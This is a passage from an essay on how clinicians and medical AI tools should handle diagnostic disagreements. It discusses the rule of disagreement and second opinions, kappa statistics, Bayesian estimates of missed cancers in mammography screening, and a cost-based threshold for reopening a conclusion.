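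Grote and Berens defend a more qualified version, which Pozzi and colleagues summarise. When a dermatologist and an algorithm classify a skin lesion differently but with about equal confidence, deferring to the algorithm seems reasonable to Grote and Berens because developers probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several experts. They concede that the dermatologist can hardly tell how much weight to give the output without knowing how the algorithm produced it. The argument from training is also weaker for a lesion unlike any those experts labelled.

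Pozzi and colleagues reply that researchers often overstate how well medical AI performs, and that deferring to it undervalues a clinician's experience and the patient's own account. The first objection will weaken as systems improve, but the second will hold as long as the software never receives what the patient says at the bedside. Kempt and colleagues, drawing on Grote and Berens, warn that if physicians have to justify every departure from an AI output, they may stop proposing diagnoses of rare diseases, where they are more likely to be wrong, and their diagnoses may become less precise overall.

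### Letting the human overrule

Laws and guidelines mostly let a person make the final decision instead. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can disregard, override or reverse its output. The American Medical Association and the World Health Organization have issued similar recommendations. This approach is quick and keeps responsibility with someone who can answer for the decision. Patients seem to want it too. *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow* reports a survey of 229 patients, of whom 153 wanted the physician's diagnosis to prevail in a disagreement, six wanted the AI's to prevail, and 56 were undecided.

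However, people who can overrule an AI system still need to know when they should. Pozzi and colleagues quote an international guideline for healthcare AI under which people should be able to overrule predictions "when necessary". A radiologist who rejects nearly every alert out of distrust for software complies with that wording, as does one who accepts nearly every alert. Pozzi and colleagues also warn that overruling a reliable system can do harm. Their example is the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, a British theme park, where five people were seriously injured after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that hardly anyone has studied comparable harm in medicine.

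Overruling an AI tool also creates work and risk for the physician. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary care. If the endocrinologist rejects it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and the patient comes to harm if the tool was right. A physician in a hurry may find it easier to order the biopsy, even when the guideline gives them the authority to overrule the tool.

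Kempt and colleagues argue that physicians keep the final decision, including the right to be wrong, but should have adequate reasons for rejecting a reasonable AI output, just as they should for rejecting a colleague's second opinion. Being willing to take the blame is not an adequate reason. The reasons also have to concern the case at hand. "The software flags too much" would not be enough, because it applies equally to every alert.

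### Calling a second physician

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement" for diagnosis. Under this rule, the physician in charge may proceed if an autonomous AI system confirms their diagnosis, but must get a second opinion from another physician if the system's diagnosis contradicts theirs.

Kempt and Nagel's argument starts from what a second opinion is for. When two physicians disagree, each can give reasons, and one may convince the other or both may see that they need more evidence. An AI system may produce an explanation that a physician can interpret, but it does not respond to the physician's reasons. A physician who disagrees with its output must therefore either adopt a diagnosis they cannot justify or ignore a source that is often right. Kempt and Nagel compare this with a trusted colleague who submits a conflicting diagnosis and dies before anyone can discuss it. The physician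 in charge should not simply adopt that diagnosis, however good the colleague's record was. Another living physician, by contrast, can discuss the case and share responsibility for the result.

The rule matches what many physicians say they would do. *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice* asked about a disagreement between a physician and an equally accurate AI, and 86 of 162 physicians would request a third opinion while 72 would favour the physician. If the AI were more accurate, 108 of 160 would request a third opinion and only 18 would follow the AI. These answers are hypothetical, and saying on a questionnaire that one would request another opinion takes less effort than requesting it in practice.

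In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel warn that physicians may get around the rule by looking at the AI diagnosis first and fitting their own to it, so that no disagreement appears. They suggest systems that respond only after the physician has made a diagnosis, as the German viewer did. They also accept an exception for places with no physician, where the need for care outweighs the concern about responsibility.

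The same article describes the second physician as breaking the tie, which does not fit the argument for the rule. Kempt and Nagel insist that without an exchange of reasons, a disagreement is merely decided in favour of one side, and this is what would happen if the second physician only cast a vote. Their reasoning requires the second physician to examine the evidence and discuss it with the first.

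#### Delay and a third answer

Pozzi and colleagues raise two practical objections. Treatment for pulmonary embolism must be prompt, so waiting for another physician could harm the patient. The second physician might also recommend a third treatment, such as thrombolysis (drugs that dissolve clots), leaving no majority.

The first objection depends on how long the second opinion takes. Dr Parker's patient is stable, and a telephone call to a colleague may take only minutes. If nobody is available in time, Dr Parker has to decide alone but can ask for a second opinion afterwards, while there is still time to change the treatment. The risk of a third answer is real when there are many treatments to choose from, but it doesn't arise when the only options are to recall a woman or not. That may be why arbitration works well enough in screening that so many programmes use it.

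A second physician can weigh the evidence afresh, but is the wrong person to consult about some disagreements. If PE-TER lacked the patient's history, it is quicker to supply that history. If the dispute is about which harm to risk, the patient's preference matters more than another physician's.

#### Whether agreement needs review too

A deeper objection concerns cases where the physician and the AI agree, which the rule leaves alone. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, argue that a physician needs a justification for treating an AI output as confirmation, just as for rejecting it. Two readers can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence, so they have to compare reasons to find out whether they really agree. An opaque system makes this comparison impossible. Jongsma and Sand infer that the rule should also require another physician after agreement, which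 would make diagnosis slower than it was without AI. They regard that as a possible reason to reject the rule.

Agreement is not proof, and shared errors need their own check, but that doesn't mean agreement and disagreement need the same review. When two readers give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, whereas two who agree may well both be right. A service with few reviewers therefore has good reason to send them where it knows there is an error. Alerts were rare in Germany, but if agreement also triggered a further reading, nearly every examination would need one.

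This reply is weaker for treatment recommendations. Monitoring and anticoagulation might both be acceptable for Dr Parker's patient, so the difference alone does not prove that anyone made an error.

### Whether an AI system can be a peer

Kempt and Nagel rely on a debate in philosophy about how people should respond when an equally competent person disagrees with them. In an example David Christensen used in 2007, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic divide a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. Christensen argues that both should become much less confident. On the *equal-weight view*, a peer's opinion counts for as much as one's own. Critics such as Thomas Kelly reply that the evidence itself still matters, so the friend who did the sum correctly may have less reason to give way.

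To count as peers, two parties need roughly the same evidence and ability to assess it. Kempt and Nagel add that in diagnosis only fully licensed physicians qualify, because a peer must be able to offer reasons and respond to them. Pozzi and colleagues note that it is already hard to establish whether two people are peers, and that the usual criteria, such as intelligence and freedom from bias, transfer badly to software. Some clinicians interviewed for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* compared consulting AI to asking a more expert colleague, while others compared it to asking a peer or a less expert colleague.

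Treating the two readings as peers can also hide why they disagree. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" that adds a clinician's and an algorithm's probabilities, then rescales the totals to sum to one. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance that a density is malignant at 0.1 and the software puts it at 0.7. The totals are 0.8 for malignant and 1.2 for benign, which rescale to 0.4 and 0.6. If the radiologist's low figure comes from an earlier biopsy record that the software lacked, 0.4 is far too high. The calculation would be easier to defend if both had seen the same evidence and were equally accurate.

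Physicians may do something similar without a formula. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) gave general practitioners descriptions of hypothetical cancer patients and the output of a real risk calculator. On average, the practitioners gave the algorithm as much weight as their own judgement, and conflict between the two did not substantially reduce the algorithm's influence. This average doesn't show whether they gave the algorithm more weight in the cases that warranted it.

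If an AI system's output raises a serious possibility that a conclusion is wrong, that is reason enough to reopen it, whether or not the system counts as a peer. A physician would reconsider a diagnosis that a laboratory result contradicted, even though the result is not a peer. Pozzi and colleagues make the related argument that a clinician and a system are independent sources of information when they track different indicators.

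### What a standard protocol can cover

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no single standard protocol should handle every kind of disagreement, because the sources of disagreement vary too much and both sides may be wrong, or right for different reasons.

These are good reasons not to fix how a disagreement is resolved, but they don't count against a fixed standard for when to start a review. Nobody can tell from PE-TER's and Dr Parker's recommendations alone whether they differ because of missing history or because of a different attitude to bleeding, so somebody has to check. Pozzi and colleagues themselves say that a disagreement should prompt the physician to suspend judgement and reconsider, which is already a brief review of the physician's own conclusion.

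One could read them more strictly, as opposing any uniform rule, including one about when to start. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, observe that some disagreements are harmless or even productive, and ask what criteria should determine which ones need resolving. A standard for when to start can allow for this. If PE-TER and Dr Parker recommended the same drug for different reasons, the patient's treatment would not change and the service could leave the difference alone. But any sensible standard would require a second look in Pozzi and Jongsma's example, where a physician wants to send a 68-year-old home with a suspected stomach or bowel problem while an AI system flags a probable cardiac event and advises immediate admission.

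Without such a standard, the physician whose conclusion is in doubt makes the choice, and the same vagueness as in "when necessary" arises at an earlier stage. A confident physician may never see the need for a review. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* takes a similar position, calling for a structured procedure for disagreements but letting the clinical context determine whether an algorithm, a second physician or a discussion with the patient should resolve them.

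The rule of disagreement works better as a starting standard than as a complete procedure, and Kempt and Nagel don't make clear when it applies. The rule applies when the AI diagnosis "contradicts" the physician's, but their introduction says that a second human opinion is necessary when the AI deviates "too far". These conditions are equivalent for a yes-or-no answer, but not for a score between 0 and 1. With a score, a service has to decide how large a difference justifies a review, which depends partly on how likely the conclusion is to be wrong.

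## Estimating how likely the conclusion is to be wrong

Most mammograms show nothing suspicious, so two people who read them will agree most of the time even if they rarely agree on which ones are suspicious. Suppose two radiologists read the same 1,000 examinations. Both flag 20, each flags another 30 that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 920. They agree on 940 examinations, or 94%, but someone who flagged nothing would agree with either radiologist 95% of the time. Of the 80 examinations that at least one radiologist flags, they agree on only 20.

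### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance. *Beyond kappa* defines it from two quantities. Observed agreement is the share of cases on which the readers match. Expected agreement is the share on which they would match if each kept flagging at the same rate but their readings had nothing to do with each other. The formula is:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

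In the example, each radiologist flags 5% of examinations. By chance, both would flag 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and both would clear 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. Expected agreement is therefore 90.5%, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 94% agreement is modest in this case.

Kappa can also understate agreement when positives are rare. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* argues that the formula treats readers as if they always guessed. If two radiologists both clear 900 normal mammograms because they can see that they are normal, kappa still attributes most of that agreement to chance. Kappa can even be negative when agreement is high. If each radiologist flags 10 of 1,000 examinations and they never flag the same one, they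 agree on 98% of the examinations, but kappa is about −0.01. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a similar scenario.

*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) compared the independent decisions of two readers for 401,682 women. The readers agreed on 93.6% of women at their first screening and 97.2% of women who had attended before, whose earlier mammograms were available for comparison. Kappa was 0.62 in both groups, so it did not reflect this difference. Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa is unsuitable for screening and recommend percentage agreement or two coefficients that depend less on how rare positives are.

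Those alternatives are better for comparing groups, but like the raw percentage, they can hide disagreement about suspicious cases. One of them, Gwet's agreement coefficient, was 0.97 for women who had attended before, almost the same as the raw percentage. Across the whole study, both readers recalled 12,667 women and disagreed about whether to recall another 14,262. A service that wants to know how often its readers disagree about suspicious cases should look at these counts directly, whichever coefficient it reports.

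### Graded readings

Many interpretations have more than two possible answers. A radiologist may grade suspicion as low, medium or high, and a disagreement between low and high is more serious than one between low and medium. Ordinary kappa counts both disagreements equally. Weighted kappa gives each pair of grades a penalty, adds up the penalties for the observed readings, and divides by the total expected by chance. The coefficient is 1 minus this ratio.

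Suppose two pairs of radiologists each grade 100 lesions, and every radiologist grades 40 as low, 20 as medium and 40 as high. Each pair agrees on 80 lesions. The first pair's 20 disagreements are all one grade apart, while the second pair's are all between low and high. Ordinary kappa is 0.69 for both. If a one-grade difference is penalized half as much as a two-grade difference, weighted kappa is 0.79 for the first pair and 0.58 for the second. If it is penalized a quarter as much, as in the common "quadratic" version, the values are 0.88 and 0.50. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the report gives the weights.

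### Disagreement between qualified people

To judge from an agreement coefficient whether an AI system disagrees with people too often, a service also needs to know how often qualified people disagree with each other on the same task. *Perineural invasion in solid tumors* gives an example from prostate biopsies, which pathologists check for cancer growing along nerves. Kappa was 0.74 between an AI system and pathologists and ranged from 0.68 to 0.75 between pathologists, so pathologists disagreed with the system about as often as with each other.

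The comparison can also expose a poor system. *Towards clinical implementation of automated segmentation of vestibular schwannomas* measured the spread of readers' estimates of a benign tumour's volume around their mean. Adding a single-centre AI model to the human readers increased the spread sharply, while adding a multi-centre model increased it only slightly. If the single-centre model's estimate differs from a radiologist's, reviewers should suspect the model first.

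The baseline for comparison has to come from similar cases and similar readers. In the English data, readers disagreed about 6.4% of women at their first screening but only 2.8% of the others. Pairs of readers who both had high recall rates disagreed most, apparently because each recalled different healthy women. An AI system with a low operating threshold would probably also produce many uninformative disagreements.

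How often radiologists disagree with each other also doesn't show whether the system or the radiologist is right. A system that agrees with them as often as they agree with each other may share their mistakes, and one that finds cancers they miss has to disagree with them more often. An unusually high disagreement rate is a reason to check the threshold, the inputs and the question being asked before reviewing cases one by one.

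### The size of a difference and its consequence

The size of a difference between two readings is not enough to tell whether it would change the treatment. Ki-67 is a protein in dividing cells, and pathologists report the percentage of tumour cells that contain it. *Automated Assessment of Ki-67 Labeling Index Using Cell-Level Detection and Classification* found that an AI system's percentages differed from the median of three pathologists' percentages by an average of 3.3 percentage points, which was within the range of variation among the pathologists.

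Whether a difference of 3.3 points matters depends on where the cut-off is. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* used a cut-off of 20% to help separate a lower-risk group of breast cancers from the rest. If a pathologist reports 18% and the AI system 21%, the two readings put the tumour in different groups. If they report 45% and 60%, the difference is five times as large but the group is the same. The article describes the 20% cut-off as somewhat arbitrary and cites research suggesting 22.5%, which would put 18% and 21% in the same group.

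A service should therefore give priority to disagreements where the readings would lead to different actions. It can build this into weighted kappa by setting the penalty to zero for two grades that lead to the same action. However, a small difference that crosses an action threshold doesn't show that the adopted reading is wrong. If one reader reports 18% and the other 21%, both may be within their normal error, and counting the cells again is a sensible response.

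*Is a score enough?* points out that an AI score has no inherent meaning and that radiologists may differ about which score warrants a biopsy. A score of 0.7 is not necessarily a 70% chance of cancer. To estimate that chance, a service has to know how often images from its own patients with that score turn out to show cancer.

### When the radiologist clears an image and the AI flags it

The probability that a conclusion is wrong depends on the base rate and both readers' errors. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 women, 0.6% have cancer. A hypothetical radiologist has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 96%, and a hypothetical AI system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Assume for now that the two readers' errors are independent, meaning that once we know whether a woman has cancer, one reader's result gives no clue to the other's.

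The radiologist clears 25% of the 600 women with cancer, or 150, and the AI system flags 80% of those, or 120. The radiologist correctly clears 96% of the 99,400 women without cancer, or 95,424, and the AI system wrongly flags 5% of those, or 4,771. The AI system therefore flags 4,891 women whom the radiologist cleared, 120 of whom have cancer. The chance that the radiologist has missed a cancer in any one of these women is 120 / 4,891, or about 2.5%.

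The general formula, which Ling, Pai and colleagues (2014) set out in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* for pairs of imperfect tests, follows the same steps. Write π for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, with H for the human and A for the AI system:

P(cancer | H clears, A flags) = π(1 − Se_H)Se_A / [π(1 − Se_H)Se_A + (1 − π)Sp_H(1 − Sp_A)]

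Of the 95,574 women whom the radiologist cleared, 150 had cancer, so the chance of a missed cancer was 0.16% before the AI output. With the AI flag, it is 2.5%. The radiologist is still very probably right, but a missed cancer is now about 16 times as likely.

Now suppose the service raises the operating threshold so that the AI system has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 75 of the 150 missed cancers and 954 of the healthy women whom the radiologist cleared. The chance that a disagreement reflects a missed cancer rises to 75 / 1,029, or about 7.3%, but 45 of the cancers that the lower threshold would have flagged no longer cause a disagreement. Which setting is better depends on the resources that reviews take and the harm that missed cancers cause.

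The Scottish service described earlier faced a similar choice. De Vries and colleagues simulated a stricter threshold and found that it would have reduced the reading workload added by the additional reviews from 6% to 4%, but missed one of the 11 extra cancers.

### Correlated errors

Assuming that human and AI errors are independent is convenient but rarely safe, because some cancers are hard for anyone to see and some harmless features look suspicious to everyone. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI system flagged 91% of the cancers that people had found at screening in the British programme, but only 25% of those that surfaced between screenings.

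One reason is that the image may show no sign of cancer. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) covers 119 cancers found between screenings in a Swiss programme. Radiologists who re-examined the screening mammograms saw no sign of cancer in 82 of them. A second reader of any kind would probably miss most of these cancers too.

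The English data allow a direct check of whether the two readers' misses were independent. Quinn and colleagues counted a woman as having cancer if doctors found it at that screening, at the next one or in between. By that definition, the first reader caught 51% of cancers and the second 54%. If their misses had been independent, the readers would have disagreed about roughly 3,400 of the 6,856 women with cancer, but they disagreed about only 680.

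Correlated misses make a disagreement weaker evidence of a missed cancer, because the AI system tends to miss the same cancers as the radiologist. As *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains, the second test's sensitivity falls among people the first test called negative. Correlated false alarms have the opposite effect. If the same harmless features mislead both readers, the AI system will flag fewer of the healthy women the radiologist has cleared, so a flag on a cleared woman is stronger evidence of cancer.

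Ling and colleagues allow for both effects with a covariance, which measures how far the two readers' results go together. They subtract it from the share of cases in which the readers would disagree if their results were independent. In the example with the lower AI threshold, that share is 0.25 × 0.80, or 0.20, among women with cancer, and the covariance can lie between 0 and 0.15. Ling and colleagues use the midpoint to represent moderate dependence, which reduces the share to 0.125, or 75 women instead of 120. For healthy women, using the midpoint reduces the share from 0.048 to 0.029. The table shows the results per 100,000 women.

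| Errors | Cancers the radiologist clears and the AI flags | Healthy women the radiologist clears and the AI flags | Chance of a missed cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 120 | 4,771 | 2.5% |
| Misses correlated | 75 | 4,771 | 1.5% |
| False alarms correlated | 120 | 2,883 | 4.0% |
| Both correlated | 75 | 2,883 | 2.5% |

The last row matches the first only because of the values in this example. If the misses are more strongly correlated than the false alarms, the conclusion is less likely to be wrong than it would be if errors were independent. This happened in England, where 418 (6.6%) of the 6,366 women whom the first reader cleared and the second wanted to recall had cancer. The formula for independent errors gives about 11%.

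To work out these correlations, a service needs both readings of the same images and the later outcome, not just a supplier's brochure. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* notes that it is difficult to estimate how two tests perform together when researchers have evaluated each one only in isolation. A disputed clause in a statute has no later outcome from which to calculate error rates.

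### When the radiologist flags an image and the AI clears it

The same calculation applies when the radiologist flags a woman and the AI system clears her. The radiologist flags 450 of the 600 women with cancer and 3,976 healthy women, so 10.2% of the women flagged have cancer. Of these flagged women, with the lower threshold and independent errors, the AI system clears 90 with cancer and 3,777 who are healthy. The chance of cancer among the women it clears falls to 90 / 3,867, or 2.3%.

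That is almost the same as the 2.5% for women whom only the AI system flagged. Yet a service that always followed the radiologist would recall the first group and send the second home. Differences in how dangerous the cancers are, or in what the radiologist knew, might justify treating the groups differently, but a general preference for human judgement would not.

Raising the AI threshold has opposite effects on the two kinds of disagreement. At the higher threshold, the AI system misses half of all cancers, so it is less reassuring when it doesn't flag an image. When only the radiologist flags the image, the chance of cancer is then 5.4% rather than 2.3%.

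The estimate also depends on what counts as a wrong conclusion. About 90% of the women whom the radiologist flags in this example are healthy. A recall only means that a woman needs further tests, so finding no cancer afterwards doesn't show that the recall was a mistake. That depends on whether a 2.3% chance of cancer is high enough to justify the tests.

### Who proved right in screening

Real screening results come close to this near-symmetry. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports a German study in which two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of 15,356 women. The AI system alone flagged 861 women, and 10 of them had cancer. One or both radiologists flagged 1,041 women whom the system did not, and 13 of them had cancer. The cancer rate was about 1.2% in both groups. Among women whom both the system and at least one radiologist flagged,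 25% had cancer.

The cancers varied in how dangerous they were. Nine of the 10 that only the AI system found were invasive, and all nine were in the lower-risk group. The 13 it missed included four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. These numbers are too small to establish a pattern. The study also had too little follow-up to count cancers that appeared later, and the panel that decided on recalls could see the AI results.

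In the German programme described at the start, about 9% of the alerts that radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.25% of the examinations that they sent to a consensus conference despite a normal tag. The rates differ so much because the software used two thresholds. According to Eisemann and colleagues, it tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as normal and left those between the two thresholds unclassified. Both an alert and a normal tag are therefore fairly strong evidence.

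### Fractures in children with fragile bones

In a study of fractures, when most radiologists disagreed with an AI system, the radiologists were usually right. Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, tested commercial software on X-rays of 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones break easily. Seven radiologists marked fractures on 336 images without AI help. In 86 cases, at least five of the seven disagreed with the software, and they were right in 76. The software had missed a fracture in 52 of those 76 cases and marked one that wasn't there in the other 24.

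The 88% figure doesn't apply to a single radiologist who disagrees with the software, because five radiologists who agree are a much stronger check than one. When the same radiologists reread the images with the AI output at least eight weeks later, each changed an average of 37 answers to match the software, and about 31 of those changes were correct. The output was therefore useful to individual radiologists, even though the software was usually wrong when it disagreed with the majority. This doesn't show that they should always have followed the software, because they chose which answers to change.

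The study's method of deciding which images showed fractures may also have favoured the seven radiologists. Two other radiologists made that decision, using earlier X-rays and clinical information that the seven did not have. If all nine made a mistake that the software did not, the study would have counted the software as wrong. The software's developers had not specifically trained it on patients with fragile bones, and its accuracy per examination was 75%, compared with about 90% in a published study of adults.

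*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* found the opposite balance. Among 454 cancers in the second breast of women who had already had breast cancer, AI alone detected 66 on the mammogram and radiologists alone detected 38. These figures don't measure false alarms because every case was a cancer, so a system that flagged every image would have scored perfectly.

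### High scores on low-suspicion lesions

In *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*, Han, Yun and colleagues (2025) compared AI scores from 0 to 100 with BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, for 194 breast lesions that a Korean clinic had biopsied or removed. BI-RADS category 4A means a chance of cancer above 2% and up to 10%, while 4B and 4C together cover chances above 10% and below 95%.

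Sixteen of the 4A lesions had AI scores of 35 or more, and seven of these (44%) were malignant, compared with 22% of all the 4A lesions. Forty-one of the 4B and 4C lesions had scores below 35, and eight of these (20%) were malignant, compared with 60% of all the 4B and 4C lesions. The AI score was therefore informative in both groups, but a low score was no reason to ignore a radiologist's suspicion, because one in five of the 4B and 4C lesions with low scores was cancer.

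Seven of the 16 lesions were cancers (44%), but with so few lesions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 70%. Han and colleagues also chose the threshold of 35 using the same lesions, which tends to make the result look better than it is. Only one radiologist took part, and the study included only biopsied lesions. This selection probably explains why 22% of the 4A lesions were malignant, more than twice the category's upper limit. Radiologists elsewhere should not assume that a 4A lesion with a high AI score has a 44% chance of being cancer.

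### Why these results do not transfer

The biggest obstacle to applying either study's results elsewhere is the difference in base rates. Fractures were present in 44% of the X-rays and 45% of the breast lesions were malignant, but only 0.6% of women in the screening example had cancer. Suppose the radiologist and AI system from that example, with the lower threshold and independent errors, kept the same sensitivity and specificity but read images from a group in which 45% had cancer. When the radiologist cleared an image and the AI system flagged it, the chance of cancer would be 77% instead of 2.5%, so the radiologist would probably be wrong even though the disagreement was the same.

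Sensitivity and specificity change too, even when the software and the hospital stay the same. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial at two London services, which set the AI system's thresholds using data from about eight years earlier. In the first weeks, the system flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had to adjust the thresholds, which would have changed any estimate of how often the AI system was right in a disagreement.

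A service therefore has to count its own disagreements and follow up the women concerned, separately for each direction and each threshold. This takes time because a precise estimate needs many disagreements. If 25 of 1,000 disagreements turn out to be missed cancers, the true rate could plausibly lie between 1.6% and 3.7%. At the error rates in the screening example, a service would have to screen more than 20,000 women to get those 1,000 disagreements. Until it has its own figures, it can use the formula with a range of plausible values, including correlated errors, and see whether its decision to review would change.

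## Setting the threshold for reopening

Whether a 2.5% chance that a radiologist has missed a cancer justifies another look at the mammogram depends on what the review costs, how often reviewers correct mistakes, and how often they overturn correct conclusions.

### A decision rule

Let q be the chance that the conclusion is wrong, r the chance that a review corrects a wrong conclusion, and L the loss that a correction averts. The expected gain from a review is then qrL. The service pays the cost of the review, c, whatever the result. There is also a chance of 1 − q that the conclusion was right, and reviewers may still overturn it. Let f be the chance that they do so and H the harm that follows. Reviewing is better than leaving the conclusion alone when:

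qrL > c + (1 − q)fH

Collecting the terms that contain q gives the threshold:

q > (c + fH) / (rL + fH)

The cost of a review and the harm from errors must be measured in the same units. Suppose a review costs 1 unit, a missed cancer does 100 units of harm and a needless recall does 10. Reviewers correct half of the wrong conclusions they see and overturn 5% of the right ones. A conclusion of no cancer is then worth reopening if the probability that it is wrong exceeds (1 + 0.5) / (50 + 0.5), or about 3%.

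The 2.5% case from the screening example falls just short of the threshold for reopening. In 1,000 such reviews, reviewers would correct half of the 25 missed cancers, a gain of 1,250 units. They would also recall about 49 healthy women, bringing the total burden to nearly 1,500 units. With the stricter operating threshold, a disagreement meant a 7.3% chance of a missed cancer. The service should review those disagreements, because 1,000 reviews would gain 3,650 units for about the same burden.

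If reviewers correct only one error in ten, the threshold rises to 1.5 / 10.5, or about 14%, and neither case meets it. Reviewers can perform this poorly if they tend to reject correct AI findings, which is a problem with how the review is conducted.

Physicians have long used the same reasoning to decide whether to order a test. Pauker and Kassirer described it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), and a textbook chapter, UCSF's *Dichotomous tests* (2018), derives the formula with a test in place of the review. The chapter's example is a $10 flu test that detects 75% of cases and gives a false alarm in 5% of people without flu. Treating a patient who has flu is worth $100, and treating one who doesn't wastes $60. The test is worth using once the chance of flu reaches 17%. If the test were free, 4% would be enough. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*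 includes any harm a test does to the patient in its cost, and c should likewise include the harm of waiting for a review.

The UCSF chapter also derives an upper threshold, above which a physician should treat without testing. The equivalent in screening would be recalling the woman without a review. With the first set of values, this is the best choice when the chance of cancer is above about 14%, assuming that the tests after recall find the cancer. Reviews are therefore worthwhile between 3% and 14%. If reviewers correct only one error in ten, that range disappears, because recalling the woman without a review is better than doing nothing once the chance of cancer exceeds 9%. A service with such poor reviews should improve them or stop holding them.

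### Choosing the values

The values above keep the arithmetic simple, but they treat a missed cancer as only as bad as the effort of 100 reviews. Most of the Scottish reviews described earlier took two or three senior readers no more than half a minute, so 100 like them would take at most two and a half hours of staff time. Most services would consider a missed cancer far worse than that. If L is 10,000 and H is 100, the threshold falls to 0.12%. In the screening example, 0.16% of the women whom the radiologist cleared had cancer, which is above this threshold even before anyone consults the AI system. A service that accepts these values should therefore have someone reread every mammogram that one radiologist has cleared, as double reading does.

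A service that is reluctant to say how bad a missed cancer is can infer a figure from its current practice. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that treating everyone with at least a 5% risk of a disease implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating someone needlessly. The Scottish service held 1,345 reviews, found 11 cancers and recalled 44 women in whom it found none. If a needless recall is as bad as holding ten reviews, the reviews were worthwhile provided that missing a cancer is at least as bad as holding 162. The calculation doesn't require separate estimates of q and r, because the 11 cancers already reflect both.

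### Which disagreements to review

Few services could estimate q for every case. Most use a simpler rule, and the formula helps to show where each one works.

Reviewing every disagreement avoids the need to choose a cut-off and prevents anyone from leaving out an awkward case, but it can create a lot of work. In one Swedish trial, arbitration rose by 38% when AI replaced the second radiologist, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*.

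Reviewing disagreements may also achieve little. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared AI output with radiologists' reports on 650 chest scans. The two differed about lung nodules, small spots that are occasionally cancers, in 546 scans. An experienced radiologist reviewed these scans and agreed with the original report in all but two, an average of one error found per 273 reviews. This rate probably understates the software's usefulness, because the radiologists had its output when they wrote their reports. They may already have adopted its correct findings, which would then not appear among the disagreements.

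LungIMPACT, a trial at five NHS trusts, had a much higher yield. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI and the radiology report differed on 28,261 of 93,326 chest X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found something that needed action in 4,994, or 19%. (The abstract gives 6,750, but that includes 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.) More than 3,000 of the findings were incidental and for a general practitioner to deal with. The experts suspected lung cancer in 672 cases, and 232 cancers were later found in that group. These counts don't show how often the original report had missed the finding, since in some cases the software may have missed it instead.

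A service can reduce the workload by ignoring disagreements that would not change what anyone does. In the formula, L is then zero, so no value of q justifies a review. Of the 546 disagreements about nodules, 206 concerned only details that would not affect the patient's care. Ignoring those still leaves 340 reviews, and someone has to decide which disagreements affect care. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues generally counted solid nodules as actionable from 6 millimetres, yet one of their examples of a missed actionable nodule measures 2 millimetres. A difference in size that is harmless today may also matter at the next scan, when a radiologist checks whether the nodule has grown.

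The same rule guards against reviewing a difference just because it is large. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) considers which parts of a language model's assessment a person should check. It objects to picking the parts on which the model and the person will probably disagree most, because those parts may not affect the outcome, and resolving the disagreement would then waste time.

Other services fix the number of reviews in advance. LungIMPACT stopped after 1,000 reviews in each of the less serious categories, leaving 1,756 X-rays unreviewed. A limit makes the workload predictable and stops trivial cases from overwhelming reviewers. However, if the service takes cases in order of arrival, a patient's chance of a review depends on how long the queue is.

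When a service cannot review every disagreement, it is better to rank the cases by AI score than to choose them at random. Suppose the service in the screening example can hold 1,000 reviews per 100,000 women. At the lower operating threshold there are 4,891 disagreements. A random 1,000 of them would include about 25 missed cancers, while the 1,000 with the highest AI scores would include about 73. The service should still review a few low-ranked cases at random, because otherwise it would never discover that the ranking was wrong.

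#### When the model is unsure

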